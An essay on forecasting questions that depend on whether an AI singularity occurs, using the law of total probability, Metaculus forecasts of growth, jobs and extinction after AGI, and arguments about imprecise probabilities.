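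Most of the same forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output or employment by now. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, separates the prediction that AI would improve very fast, which came true, from the prediction that it would transform the world, which so far has not. In Nielsen's terms, the past two years have provided strong evidence about A, some early evidence about B, and almost none about C. A forecaster's accuracy about FrontierMath in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the same person will be right about wages or governments in 2040.

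Someone scoring population forecasts in 1975 would have reached much the same verdict as Todd, because von Foerster's curve was still more accurate than the experts' forecasts, even though the growth rate had already peaked. Forecasting the population in 2026 required asking what was driving the growth and how long it could continue. For AI, the equivalent questions are what the value of r is and how much computing power is available for experiments.

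## Why a question about 2040 already needs a view of the world after a singularity

Many forecasts that seem unrelated to a singularity depend on whether one happens. In July 2026 Scott Alexander tested an AI forecaster, a language model run by a program that guides it through lengthy research, and described the result in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Some Silicon Valley philanthropists had recently started a project to end respiratory infections, so he asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. FutureSearch's system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's rival AI gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the wording.

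FutureSearch's AI explained its answer by citing four obstacles to halving colds in 14 years. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of work on vaccines has failed. The project expects to have products on the market in five to seven years at the earliest, which leaves little time for trials, approval and wide use. People may not bother to use a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness. And since nobody in the United States routinely counts colds, even a real fall would be hard to prove. The AI concluded that reaching the goal "without transformative AI acceleration" would be extraordinarily difficult.

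That phrase adds a condition that Alexander's question did not contain. He asked about the real 2040, including whatever AI does to medicine before then. The AI seems to have made a forecast for a world in which AI does not speed up medicine, then given it as the answer for every world. The close agreement of the other two forecasters is not reassuring if they made the same assumption.

### Three numbers behind the answer

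Let X mean that colds fall by half by 2040, and let S mean that a singularity comes early enough to matter, say AI by 2035 that does medical research far faster than people. S either happens or doesn't, so

P(X) = P(X and S) + P(X and not S).

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and S) equals P(X|S)·P(S), and the other term splits in the same way. So

P(X) = P(X|S)·P(S) + P(X|not S)·(1 − P(S)).

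This is the law of total probability. It requires no assumptions about AI or medicine, and a forecaster whose probabilities are inconsistent with it has made an arithmetic error.

For illustration, take the AI's 7% as P(X|not S) and suppose that P(S) is 50%. Then

P(X) = 0.5·P(X|S) + 0.035.

The answer is 3.5% if a singularity is certain not to halve colds, and 53.5% if it is certain to halve them. Someone who accepts Vinge's unpredictability thesis, and so declines to estimate P(X|S), can say only that the answer lies between these two numbers. The gap between them is 50 points, which equals P(S), because moving P(X|S) from 0 to 1 always adds P(S) to the total. Understanding the world without a singularity better would not narrow this gap.

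| P(S) | Lowest possible P(X) | Highest possible P(X) | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.7% | 10.7% | 4 points |
| 20% | 5.6% | 25.6% | 20 points |
| 50% | 3.5% | 53.5% | 50 points |
| 90% | 0.7% | 90.7% | 90 points |

Someone who thinks a singularity is very unlikely can ignore it with little effect on their forecasts. But forecasters on Metaculus give a 75% chance of general AI by October 2036. If someone accepts that figure and thinks general AI would transform medical research, but has no view of the world after that, they can only place the probability of a new vaccine by 2040 within a range 75 percentage points wide, and reading more about vaccines won't narrow it.

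Ordinary reasoning about P(X|S) can narrow the range for P(X). The AI's four obstacles must all be overcome. Suppose each has a 51.4% chance of being overcome, given that the earlier ones have been, so that the chance of overcoming all four is 7%. A singularity that solved the biology and changed nothing else would raise the chance to 14%. If it also made trials and approval fast enough, the chance would be 26%, since people would still have to use the spray and somebody would have to count the colds. With P(S) at 50%, this puts P(X) between about 10% and 17%, compared with 3.5% to 53.5% before. The weak point is the assumption that a singularity would not change people's habits or the collection of statistics. It might remove all four obstacles, or kill everybody, in which case it is unclear what the question about colds means.

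A singularity makes almost no difference to some questions. Astronomers expect a total solar eclipse over the United States on 12 August 2045, and a forecaster can agree without a theory of superintelligence. But the forecaster still has a view of P(X|S), namely that it equals P(X|not S).

### Forecasts that contain a view already

Perhaps the AI did allow for a singularity, and 7% was its value for P(X). Then P(X and S) is at most 7%, so if P(S) is 50%, P(X|S) is at most 14%. Its answer would imply at least an 86% chance that colds won't be halved even if AI transforms medical research. That is a definite view of the world after a singularity. Someone could defend it, perhaps by pointing to how few people would use the spray, but the AI didn't argue for it.

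Confident forecasts of ordinary life imply even more. Suppose a planner is 80% sure that AGI will arrive by 2040 and 90% sure that most American adults will still have paid jobs in that year. The planner may never have thought about the two together. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the general limits for such cases:

P(X) + P(S) − 1 ≤ P(X and S) ≤ the smaller of P(X) and P(S).

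(If the left side is negative, the lower limit is zero.) Here the chance of AGI and jobs together is at least 70%. Dividing this by the 80% chance of AGI gives at least an 87.5% chance that most adults will still have jobs if AGI arrives. Many economists would dispute that figure, and the planner may not have realized that their own forecasts imply it.

Like any conditional probability, P(X|S) reflects whatever tends to accompany S, as well as what S causes. People who want advice usually need to know what an action would cause. In Alexander's example, a party is choosing a presidential candidate. A socialist might have a 90% chance of winning if nominated, and a moderate 50%, but only because parties nominate socialists in economic crises, when voters turn against the government anyway. Nominating the socialist in normal times would not give the party a 90% chance. After seeing a draft of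 Alexander's essay, FutureSearch added a way to ask for the causal probability. That probability is more useful to the party, but using it in the law of total probability would give the wrong answer.

### Thirty per cent growth in 2127, or 2055

The law of total probability also explains a forecast that looks absurd. In February 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave 2127 as the median date for the first year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by 30%. The highest annual growth of the past sixty years was 6.6%. The forecasters' median for a demanding form of AGI was 2055, and they expected superintelligence soon afterwards. Read separately, these medians suggest that machines at least as clever as people would exist for about seventy years before output grew that fast. *Economic Impacts of Artificial General Intelligence*, an entry in a Metaculus essay contest, tried to reconcile the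 two dates.

The forecasters expected a shorter wait. Their median gap between AGI and a year of 25% growth, supposing both occur, was 3.6 years. A short gap fits a model of Hanson's described in the essay, in which the economy's doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months once machines can do people's work. But the forecasters gave only a 67% chance that 30% growth would come within 15 years of human-level AI. AGI might be too expensive to copy or might cause a disaster, or such growth might be too hard to achieve even for superintelligence.

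Let S now mean that AGI arrives by a certain date, and X that 30% growth follows within 15 years of that date. The community saw little chance of such growth before AGI, so P(X) is roughly 0.67·P(S). It reaches 50% when P(S) reaches 75%, which the 2022 forecasts put in 2090. Adding 15 years gives 2105, fairly close to 2127. The community also gave a 33% chance that no such year would come before 2199, which is the remainder if AGI is certain to come eventually and has a 67% chance of setting off the growth. The 2120s were therefore when the combined chance of AGI arriving and growth following reached about 50%, rather than a decade in which the growth was especially likely to start.

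A median date of this kind depends heavily on P(X|S). If explosive growth is certain to follow AGI, its median date comes soon after AGI's, in the late 2050s on the 2022 figures. If explosive growth has a 67% chance of following AGI, its median date comes only after the probability of AGI reaches 75%. With a 58% chance, the probability of AGI must reach 86%. With a chance below 50%, explosive growth has no median date, because its overall probability never reaches 50%.

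The forecast date has since moved much earlier. Metaculus put it at March 2051 in October 2024, and Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) put it at January 2055 in November 2025. Meanwhile, forecasters became less sure that AGI would bring such growth. The probability in Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) had fallen from 67% to 58% by October 2025. The shift of 72 years therefore probably came from earlier dates for AGI, though the median for AGI has moved by only about 25 years, to November 2030. The old growth forecast lay on a flat part of the probability curve, where a change of a few percentage points moves the date by decades. The new one still does to some extent, since only half of the probability lies between December 2035 and 2123.

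The expected gap between AGI and 25% growth has hardly changed. It was 3.35 years in July 2026, according to Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*. Metaculus forecasters also don't seem to expect growth to rise gradually. The forecasts listed beside *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* include a median of January 2053 for growth above 6%, only two years before the median for 30%.

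Other forecasts on the site contradict the 2055 date. In Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be*, the median forecast for the best year of this century was 11.3% in August 2026, and the upper quartile was 28.9%. This implies less than a 25% chance of a year with 30% growth before 2101, compared with a 50% chance before 2055 on the date question. In September 2025, forecasters in Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* gave about a 16% chance of such a year before 2043, compared with 25% by the end of 2035 on the date question. The community's 2022 forecasts were also inconsistent. Forecasters gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2055 and a 67% chance of explosive growth after it, which together imply a 33.5% chance of explosive growth by 2070, but they gave only a 30% chance for the whole century.

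These small crowds, of 37 to 114 people in the recent cases, answered at different times and did not have to be consistent. Still, forecasters who wrote down P(S) and P(X|S) before answering would see most of these conflicts at once. They can easily miss them if they think about the past sixty years when asked about the highest growth rate, and about AI when asked about the date.

### The case against stating the number

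None of this shows that anybody can know P(X|S). A sceptic can accept the law of total probability and argue that if P(X|S) is unknowable and S is a real possibility, then P(X) is unknowable too, so nobody can answer the question about colds in 2040. On this view, forecasters who guess P(X|S) are averaging a made-up number with a sound one, which hides the guess.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made the fullest case for such scepticism in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), two years before their joint essay with Bommasani. They consider forecasts that AI will cause human extinction. They see only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it, and argue that all three fail.

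Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting similar past cases, called a reference class. Insurers do this with drivers, and they can tolerate estimates that vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that similarity is a matter of degree. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had done so before, but forecasters could still look at failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. Extinction by AI is much less similar to anything on record. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes, but neither is evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

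A good theory can take the place of past cases. No one has observed an asteroid strike big enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have records of thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that there is no comparable theory for technological progress and government. Attempts to predict when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with brains rest on much less certain assumptions, and don't address the loss of control.

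That leaves personal judgment, which people might trust because of the forecaster's record. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The estimates of an expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differed by a factor of at least a hundred. Their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer, for example that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold.

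Forecasters' scores also can't show whom to believe about such rare events. Kapoor and Narayanan imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability. One reports it, while the other never gives a probability below 1% and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Because such events almost never happen, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to reliably show who was better.

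Kapoor and Narayanan argue that these probabilities do harm when governments use them. In their view, a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and a probability without evidence is such a belief. Even a 1% risk, multiplied by billions of lives, would seem to justify stopping AI development.

Only part of this argument applies to questions other than extinction, and the two authors limit it themselves. They don't object to extinction forecasts as academic work, think such forecasts may help private decision-makers, and approve of forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. The argument about scores depends on tiny probabilities, so it doesn't carry over to colds, where P(X|S) might be 10% or 60%. The lack of a reference class is still a partial problem there. Nobody has seen superhuman medical research, but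 there are plenty of records of how long regulators take and how many people accept a free vaccine. Those records are less reliable in a world after S, but still useful. Past experience may cover very little of a question such as whether people will still have governments.

Even an admirer of forecasters may make the same argument. Alexander also asked the two AIs for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave 1% and 2.2%. People close to him are putting money and effort into such a treaty. He decided that the question was outside what AI forecasters are good at, although they now do about as well as the best people on short-range questions. He admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject their forecasts the first time they conflicted with his worldview.

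### Beliefs as ranges

People who distrust single numbers can still use probability by stating a belief as a range. Philosophers usually model this kind of imprecise probability as a set of probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion. The committee believes whatever all its members agree on. It thinks X more likely than Y only if every member does, and otherwise suspends judgment.

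The main argument for giving a probability as a range is that a range can show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has watched a fair coin land a hundred times, with about half heads, should give 50% for heads on the next toss. For a bent coin that nobody has tossed, the usual answer is also 50%, because there is no reason to favour either side. Ranges can distinguish the two cases by giving 50% for the first coin and 0% to 100% for the second.

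Most cases lack even the coin's symmetry. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp* describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste from a bag. It is hard to justify 54% rather than 18% as the probability that the next object is toothpaste. Elga thinks a rational person should have a precise number anyway, but people who disagree with him now often cite the example.

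On the view that favours ranges, the range should widen gradually as the evidence gets thinner, with no sharp line between precedented and unprecedented events. It should span a point or two for an election next month, more for the economy in ten years, and far more for life after superintelligence. In the example of the colds, suppose that P(X|S) could reasonably be anything from 10% to 60%. If P(S) is 50%, P(X) runs from 8.5% to 33.5%. If P(S) could also be anything from 30% to 70%, P(X) runs from 7.9% to 44.1%.

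A forecaster who wants to average over the range to get a single number has to choose how to average, and the choice can change the result. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) illustrates this with a well-known puzzle about a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. Spreading probability evenly over the length of the side gives a 50% chance that a cube's side is under half a metre. Spreading it evenly over the area of a face gives 25%, although both methods are meant to assume nothing.

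Forecasts of an intelligence explosion have the same difficulty. The 58% chance that software progress speeds up came from spreading probability evenly over the logarithm of r, within Davidson and Houlden's range. Spreading it evenly over r itself gives 81%, and spreading it evenly over 1/r, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, gives 32.5%. All three choices are reasonable, so a forecaster with no further evidence has better grounds for "between a third and four fifths" than for any one figure.

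DiGiovanni also responds to people who cite the success of precise forecasts. Superforecasters' exact figures do beat chance in geopolitics, and rounding them too much would lose information, so some precision is useful in that field. But this doesn't show how much precision is useful in forecasts about a world with superintelligence, where nobody has a forecasting track record.

A range has two endpoints, and each is as hard to justify as a single number. DiGiovanni concedes this but thinks ranges still involve less arbitrariness, which seems right when the range is moderate. A very wide range has a worse problem, which is that evidence barely narrows it. Suppose the committee for the bent coin includes every possible opinion, and the coin then lands heads a hundred times in a row. Some members were so sure of a bias towards tails that they still expect tails next time, while others expect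 heads, so the range is almost as wide as before. To learn from evidence about AI, a forecaster therefore has to exclude some opinions at the start, which already requires a judgment about what the world after a singularity might be like.

### What a decision reveals

People who refuse to state P(X|S) still have to act. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a factory for cold remedies, which will return $125 million if colds are still common in 2040 and nothing if they have halved. It breaks even if P(X) is 20%. With P(S) at 50% and P(X|not S) at 7%, that happens when

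P(X|S) = (0.20 − 0.035) / 0.5 = 33%.

Building makes sense for the company only if P(X|S) is below 33%. Its directors may say that nothing can be known about medicine after a singularity, but they still have to decide whether to build, and either way they act as though they had judged which side of 33% P(X|S) falls on.

The calculation gives less information than defenders of precise numbers sometimes claim. A decision to build is compatible with both 5% and 30%, so it shows at most that the directors' probability is below the break-even point. They may also have chosen to build for another reason, such as keeping a town employed. The directors don't need a precise number when the whole range of plausible probabilities is on one side of the break-even point. If the factory would return $200 million, for example, it breaks even at a P(X|S) of 93%, far above the range of 10% to 60%, so they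 can build without settling on a number.

When the line falls inside the range, DiGiovanni's rule permits either choice, and other considerations may decide. This differs from indifference, although economists have often replied that the two are the same. People who are indifferent will switch for a small bonus, but directors who can't compare the two options may remain undecided when the return rises from $125 million to $126 million, because the extra million is tiny compared with what they don't know.

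Elga's objection to this freedom uses two bets on the stranger's bag. The first loses $10 if the next object is toothpaste and wins $15 if it isn't. The second wins $15 if it is toothpaste and loses $10 if it isn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. Someone whose probability for toothpaste ranges from 10% to 80% may refuse the first bet, because it loses money on average if the probability is 80%, and may then refuse the second, because it loses money on average if the probability is 10%. Each refusal is permissible, but refusing both bets gives up the guaranteed $5.

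Someone who defends using ranges can answer that taking both bets is better than refusing both at every probability in the range, so the rule forbids refusing both if the person treats them as one plan. That works for an individual who knows about both bets in advance and sticks to the plan, but governments rarely work this way. A pensions ministry may assume that people will earn wages until 2070 while a research ministry in the same government assumes that machines will do most work by 2045. Each assumption may lie within a reasonable range, but citizens fund both policies. This is a good practical reason for large organisations that make many linked decisions to agree on a working number, even if nobody quite believes it.

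A very wide range can also permit too much. Critics say that if people are uncertain enough about the distant future, DiGiovanni's rule lets them give to almost any charity, because some members of the committee will favour each one. DiGiovanni accepts this for attempts to do the most good over all of time and attributes it to the ambition of the goal. The rule still gives clear advice for local goals, since no sensible member of the committee recommends walking blindly into traffic. Whether it gives clear advice on a question about 2040 depends largely on how wide the range for P(X|S) is.

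### Vague words and hidden disagreement

Stating P(S) and P(X|S) separately also helps people find disagreements they would miss if they compared only their overall forecasts. Suppose two people both say that colds are "unlikely" to halve by 2040. One gives S a 5% chance and is 95% sure that it would halve colds. The other gives S a 90% chance but thinks it would halve colds only 12% of the time. If both accept 7% for a world without S, their totals are 11.4% and 11.5%. If a singularity then comes in 2032, the first person's forecast will jump to 95%, while the second's will rise only to 12%.

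Kapoor and Narayanan reply that readers turn the numbers back into vague feelings. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an AI optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Experts were bewildered, and Kapoor and Narayanan would call someone an optimist only if their figure were about a thousand times smaller. Because Khan gave a number, they could at least see that they disagreed with her, which they couldn't have seen from the word "optimist" alone. But the number gave neither side a reason to change its mind, and a minister who hears "15%" may wrongly assume that somebody measured it.

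Forecasters who avoid numbers still have to judge which outcomes are more likely. Kapoor and Narayanan think forecasts of extinction risk have no basis, but they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase that risk, which is a claim about which of two probabilities is larger. One of their readers asked whether the uncertainty applied in both directions. They also recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the same reader asked why the policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that those who want to restrict people's freedom carry the burden of proof. That is a respectable political principle for deciding who must give way when nobody knows the risk, but it doesn't help predict what will happen.

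Another reader pointed out that a forecast that already includes everyone's precautions can't show whether those precautions are worth taking, however accurate it is. If people would certainly deflect any dangerous asteroid, the probability of dying from one is close to zero, but people still need to prepare. Analysts can leave human action out of an estimate for asteroids, but not for AI, because people build AI and try to make it controllable as part of the same work. A legislature therefore needs at least two conditional forecasts, one with the law it is considering and one without, rather than a single P(X|S) that mixes them together.

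Forecasters can meet many of these objections by publishing separate estimates with and without a singularity instead of the total. For colds, a forecaster might publish 7% without a singularity and 10% to 60% with one, and let readers supply their own P(S). A reader who puts P(S) at 20% gets a total between 7.6% and 17.6%, and one who puts it at 80% gets between 9.4% and 49.4%. The first reader can plan much as usual, while the second would benefit most from finding out what a singularity would do to medicine.

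## What Metaculus forecasters said about the world five years after AGI

Forecasts that assume AGI arrives already exist for many quantities. On 22 July 2024 Metaculus opened *Five Years After AGI*, a series of 33 questions about growth, jobs, poverty, democracy and human survival five years after AGI arrives, whenever that is. An earlier series, *AGI Outcomes* (2023), had 56 questions spread over the next hundred years.

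Will Aldred, who then worked at Metaculus and wrote many of the questions, explained the reason for the series in *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*. The leaders of AGI companies talked readily about the scientific advances they expected, but seemed "deliberately vague" about how much power their companies would have, whether some of the advances might backfire, and how AGI would be used for "the benefit of all". Aldred put the chance of doom at about 60%, but thought the worlds in which people survive were worth planning for.

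### How such a question forces an answer

The question about economic growth is conditional on AGI having arrived, so even a forecaster who thinks AGI is a century away can answer it. Forecasters must predict the growth rate of world output after inflation, a figure statisticians publish every year, so a general claim such as "it will change everything" isn't enough. Their answers therefore express only what they believe about the world after AGI, not when they expect AGI to arrive.

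Metaculus asks forecasters for a full probability distribution. On the growth question, they draw a curve over rates from −5% to 100% a year. They can combine up to five bell-shaped curves, so someone who expects either stagnation or explosive growth can draw two peaks. Someone who thinks nothing can be known might spread the probability evenly, but this would be a bold forecast because it implies a 76% chance that growth exceeds 20% a year.

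Because Metaculus annuls a conditional question when its condition fails, honest answers are the best ones. Suppose a forecaster thinks X has probability p if S happens, and states q. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is

P(S) · [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²],

because the worlds without S add nothing. P(S) only multiplies the bracket, and the bracket is smallest when q = p. So the forecaster does best by stating P(X|S), whether S seems almost certain or very unlikely. Metaculus uses a different scoring formula, but the same reasoning holds for any proper scoring rule.

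Forecasters choose which questions to answer, however. About 1,900 people have forecast the date of general AI on Metaculus, but only 35 have forecast growth five years after AGI. People who believe in Vinge's wall can skip the growth question, and sceptics about AGI have little reason to answer a question they expect Metaculus to annul. The answers therefore come from people who thought AGI likely enough, and the world after it predictable enough, to make a forecast worthwhile.

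### Which AGI starts the clock

The introduction to the series doesn't define AGI, and Metaculus has two tests for it. An early version of the easier one appears in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* A single system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots
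- get 90% on a set of sentences that take common sense to understand
- reach the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam
- explore all 24 rooms of the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

This question was still open in October 2026. By then AI had already scored 94% on the very hard problems of FrontierMath, so the question can't have stayed open because AI was unable to do school mathematics.

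The harder test includes the two-hour Turing test and the model car. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* reproduces the test's other requirements, an average of 90% on an exam covering many subjects and 90% on interview-level programming problems. Manifold's version also requires at least 75% in every subject, while the March 2026 version in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has no such minimum.

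Based on the October 2026 medians, five years after AGI would be September 2032 if AGI is dated by the easier test, and November 2035 if it is dated by the harder one. The forecast should depend on which test is used, because a machine that passed the easier test might be good at puzzles and little else, and might have had little effect on the economy five years later.

### What happens if AGI comes late

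The questions about growth, jobs and extinction close on 1 January 2036, so five years can pass after AGI before they close only if AGI arrives by 1 January 2031. In August 2025, the median in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was July 2032, and in October it was June 2033. On this harder test for AGI, the community thought the questions would probably close before the five years had passed. By October 2026 the median had moved to 8 November 2030, which made the chance that the five years would pass in time about even.

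Metaculus' general rules allow two outcomes. The site could stop taking forecasts in 2036 and wait for the answer, since the resolution date shown with a question is often only approximate. Or its administrators could decide that the condition has failed and annul the question.

If the question were annulled when AGI had not come by 2031, forecasters would get a score only if AGI came by then. Their best answer would therefore be P(X|AGI by 2031), which may be far from P(X|AGI). Suppose a treatment that greatly extends life has a 30% chance of being widely available five years after AGI if AGI comes by 2031, and an 80% chance if AGI comes later, because ordinary medicine will have had more time. If AGI is equally likely to come by 2031 or later, the answer to the question as worded is 55%, but forecasters would get the best expected score by answering 30%.

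The series does include a question about such treatments, Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be widely available radical life extension treatment?* (2024). It closes in 2086, so only a very late AGI would cause this problem.

Metaculus forecasters think AGI poses a greater existential risk if it arrives sooner. In October 2025, 104 of them put the risk at 40% if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029 and 29% if it arrives in the 2030s, according to figures shown beside a question by the user casens (2021), *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*.

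### The answers in October 2026

The table gives the Metaculus community's median forecast for each quantity and its probability for each event, as listed on 26 October 2026. Each range runs from the lower to the upper quartile, so the forecasters thought the true value was as likely to fall outside the range as inside it.

| Five years after AGI | Median or probability | Range | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
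| Yearly growth of world output | 7.41% | 3.38–11.6% | 35 |
| US employment-to-population ratio | 39.7% | 17.7–55.6% | 28 |
| World output per head, biological humans only | $25,700 | $19,000–36,200 | 18 |
| World output per head, counting digital humans | $23,800 | $17,900–33,700 | 17 |
| People in extreme poverty | 6.47% | 3.19–8.26% | 35 |
| US inequality (Gini index) | 48.7 | 39.8–58.7 | 29 |
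| Yearly deaths from infectious disease per 100,000 people | 70.7 | 40.9–103 | 14 |
| Biological human population | 8.79 billion | 8.4–9.28 billion | 41 |
| Humans extinct | 1% | | 168 |
| Human mind uploading has happened | 4.5% | | 85 |
| An AI windfall clause activated | 1% | | 41 |

(Mind uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer. A windfall clause is a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become enormous.)

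Growth of 7.41% would be higher than in any of the past sixty years, but output would still take almost ten years to double. The forecast for jobs is more dramatic. Just under 60% of American adults have work now, and the lowest figure during the Covid-19 pandemic was 51.3%. A fall to 39.7% would eliminate a third of jobs, more than 50 million. Forecasters see a one in four chance that fewer than 18% of adults will be working.

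Other forecasts resemble the present. The forecast population of 8.79 billion is about what current trends would produce by the mid-2030s. The median in Aldred's *Five years after AGI, how much democracy will there be?* (2024) was 13% in November 2025. If that is the share of humanity living in liberal democracies, it is the same as the share in 2025, because Metaculus forecasters put the number of such people that year at 1.09 billion, also 13%.

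The forecasters gave fairly clear answers on the subjects that Aldred found the companies vague about. They thought it 87% likely that the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a for-profit corporation, and 11% likely that it will be part of a government project. Hardly any of them expected a windfall clause to pay out. In July 2026, the 181 forecasters in Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there be universal basic income?* put the chance at 25%. Figures shown beside Aldred's *Five years after AGI, will AI philosophical competence be solved?* (2024) include a 5% chance of a "long reflection", a proposed period in which people work out what is worth aiming for before doing anything irreversible.

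### Growth forecasts fell as AI sped up

In October 2024, the median forecast for the world's real annual GDP growth after AGI was 9.27%. It was 9.45% in June 2025, according to Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual GDP growth?* (2024), and had dropped to 7.41% by October 2026. The upper quartile fell more over those last sixteen months, from 23.3% to 11.6%. At 23.3% a year, output would nearly triple in five years, while at 11.6% it would grow by 73%.

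So the forecasters came to think explosive growth much less likely, even as AI was exceeding most predictions and the expected date of general AI was moving closer. This may be reasonable, because an AGI that arrives sooner would have fewer chips, power stations and robots to work with, and so less chance of changing the economy within five years. But the number of forecasters rose only from 32 to 35, and Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a few people changing their forecasts could have caused the whole shift.

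### Checking one answer against another

The forecasts for growth and output per head should agree, since growth largely determines output per head. World output per head is now about $14,000 at market exchange rates, or about $22,000 after adjusting for price differences between countries. If it rises by 2% a year until general AI arrives in late 2030, five years of 7.41% economic growth, with the population growing slowly, would then bring it to about $21,000 on the first measure and $33,000 on the second.

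The forecast of $25,700 requires growth after AGI of about 12% a year at market exchange rates, but only a little over 2% with the adjustment. Both rates lie outside the range on the growth question. The meaning of the inequality forecast also depends on the method of measurement. The Gini index runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has all of it. The American figure today is about 42 by the World Bank's method and 48 or 49 by the Census Bureau's, so a forecast of 48.7 means a large rise in inequality by the first method and no change by the second. Forecasters who overlook such a detail in the resolution criteria are forecasting a different quantity from the others.

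The energy forecast is also hard to reconcile with growth of 7.41%. The median in Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024) was about 425,000 terawatt-hours a year in February 2025, and it had barely changed by November. That is more than twice today's consumption of about 180,000. If output grows by 3% a year until late 2030 and by 7.41% for five years after that, it rises by about 60%. Energy use per dollar of output, which has been falling for decades, would have to rise by 40% or more. Data centres might cause such a rise, but more likely the energy question attracted people who expect faster growth.

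Metaculus forecasters predicted output per head both with and without digital people counted in the population. If total output is the same in both questions, counting digital people can only lower output per head. In October 2026, the forecast that counted them was 7% lower, a difference that requires about 700 million digital people. But the forecasters thought uploading unlikely, and figures shown beside Aldred's *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* (2024) gave the number of digital people, if there are any, as 375,000, with a range from 659 to 377 million. In the earliest figures, the forecast that counted digital people was higher, with a median of $31,400 in October 2024, compared with $28,300 without them in February 2025. Only 14 and 15 people had answered these questions.

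Metaculus forecasts of average growth and of the first year of 25% growth mostly agree, though they seem to conflict. Forecasters expect growth to average 7.41% over the five years after AGI, yet they expect the first 25% year 3.35 years after AGI, which seems far too soon for that average. But the 3.35-year figure assumes that such a year comes at all. On a related question, forecasters gave a 58% chance that growth of 30% would follow human-level AI within 15 years. Half of that is 29%, a rough estimate of the chance of a 25% year within 3.35 years of AGI. On the growth question, they gave a 25% chance that the average would exceed 11.6%. Growth of 3%, 6%, 12%, 25% and 25% in successive years would average 13.8%, so the two forecasts imply about the same risk of explosive growth. It is still odd that in March 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*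 gave a one in four chance that the 25% year would come almost two years or more *before* AGI.

### From weak AGI to superintelligence

The forecasts together put superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before general AI, and this mismatch was larger a year earlier. In October 2025, the forecast date for weak AGI was 27 September 2027 and the median wait from weak AGI to superintelligence was 32.6 months. That put superintelligence in June 2030, three years before the median date for general AI at that time.

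The different definitions explain some of this, but the sum is also misleading, because medians don't add up the way averages do. Suppose two independent waits are each equally likely to last no time, one year or ten years. Each has a median of one year, so the medians sum to two years. The nine equally likely totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 20 years, so the median total is 10 years. The forecasts are similarly lopsided, with a range of 8.45 to 117 months around the median of 28.1. In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 12.1% chance that the wait would exceed fifty years. A proper median date for superintelligence would therefore be later than January 2030, and perhaps later than the median date for general AI.

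Whichever AGI test the five years are counted from, though, the typical forecaster seems to expect superintelligence well before they end. Counting from weak AGI, it would have existed for almost three years by then. These are therefore forecasts about a world with superintelligence, although their titles mention only AGI, and they are surprisingly modest for such a world. Growth of 7.41% and a 4.5% chance of uploading make sense if even superintelligence needs many years to change factories, hospitals and laws, but the growth forecast is harder to reconcile with superintelligence if people made it with a clever office assistant in mind. More than 300 people forecast the wait between AGI and superintelligence and only 35 forecast growth, so they may be different people.

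### One per cent or thirteen

By October 2024, 70 people had answered Aldred's *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (2024). Their median forecast was 1% and their mean was 13.2%. At least half of them said 1% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 25%. The median, which doesn't reflect this disagreement, has changed little since. It was 2% in October 2025, with 142 forecasters, and 1% a year later, with 168.

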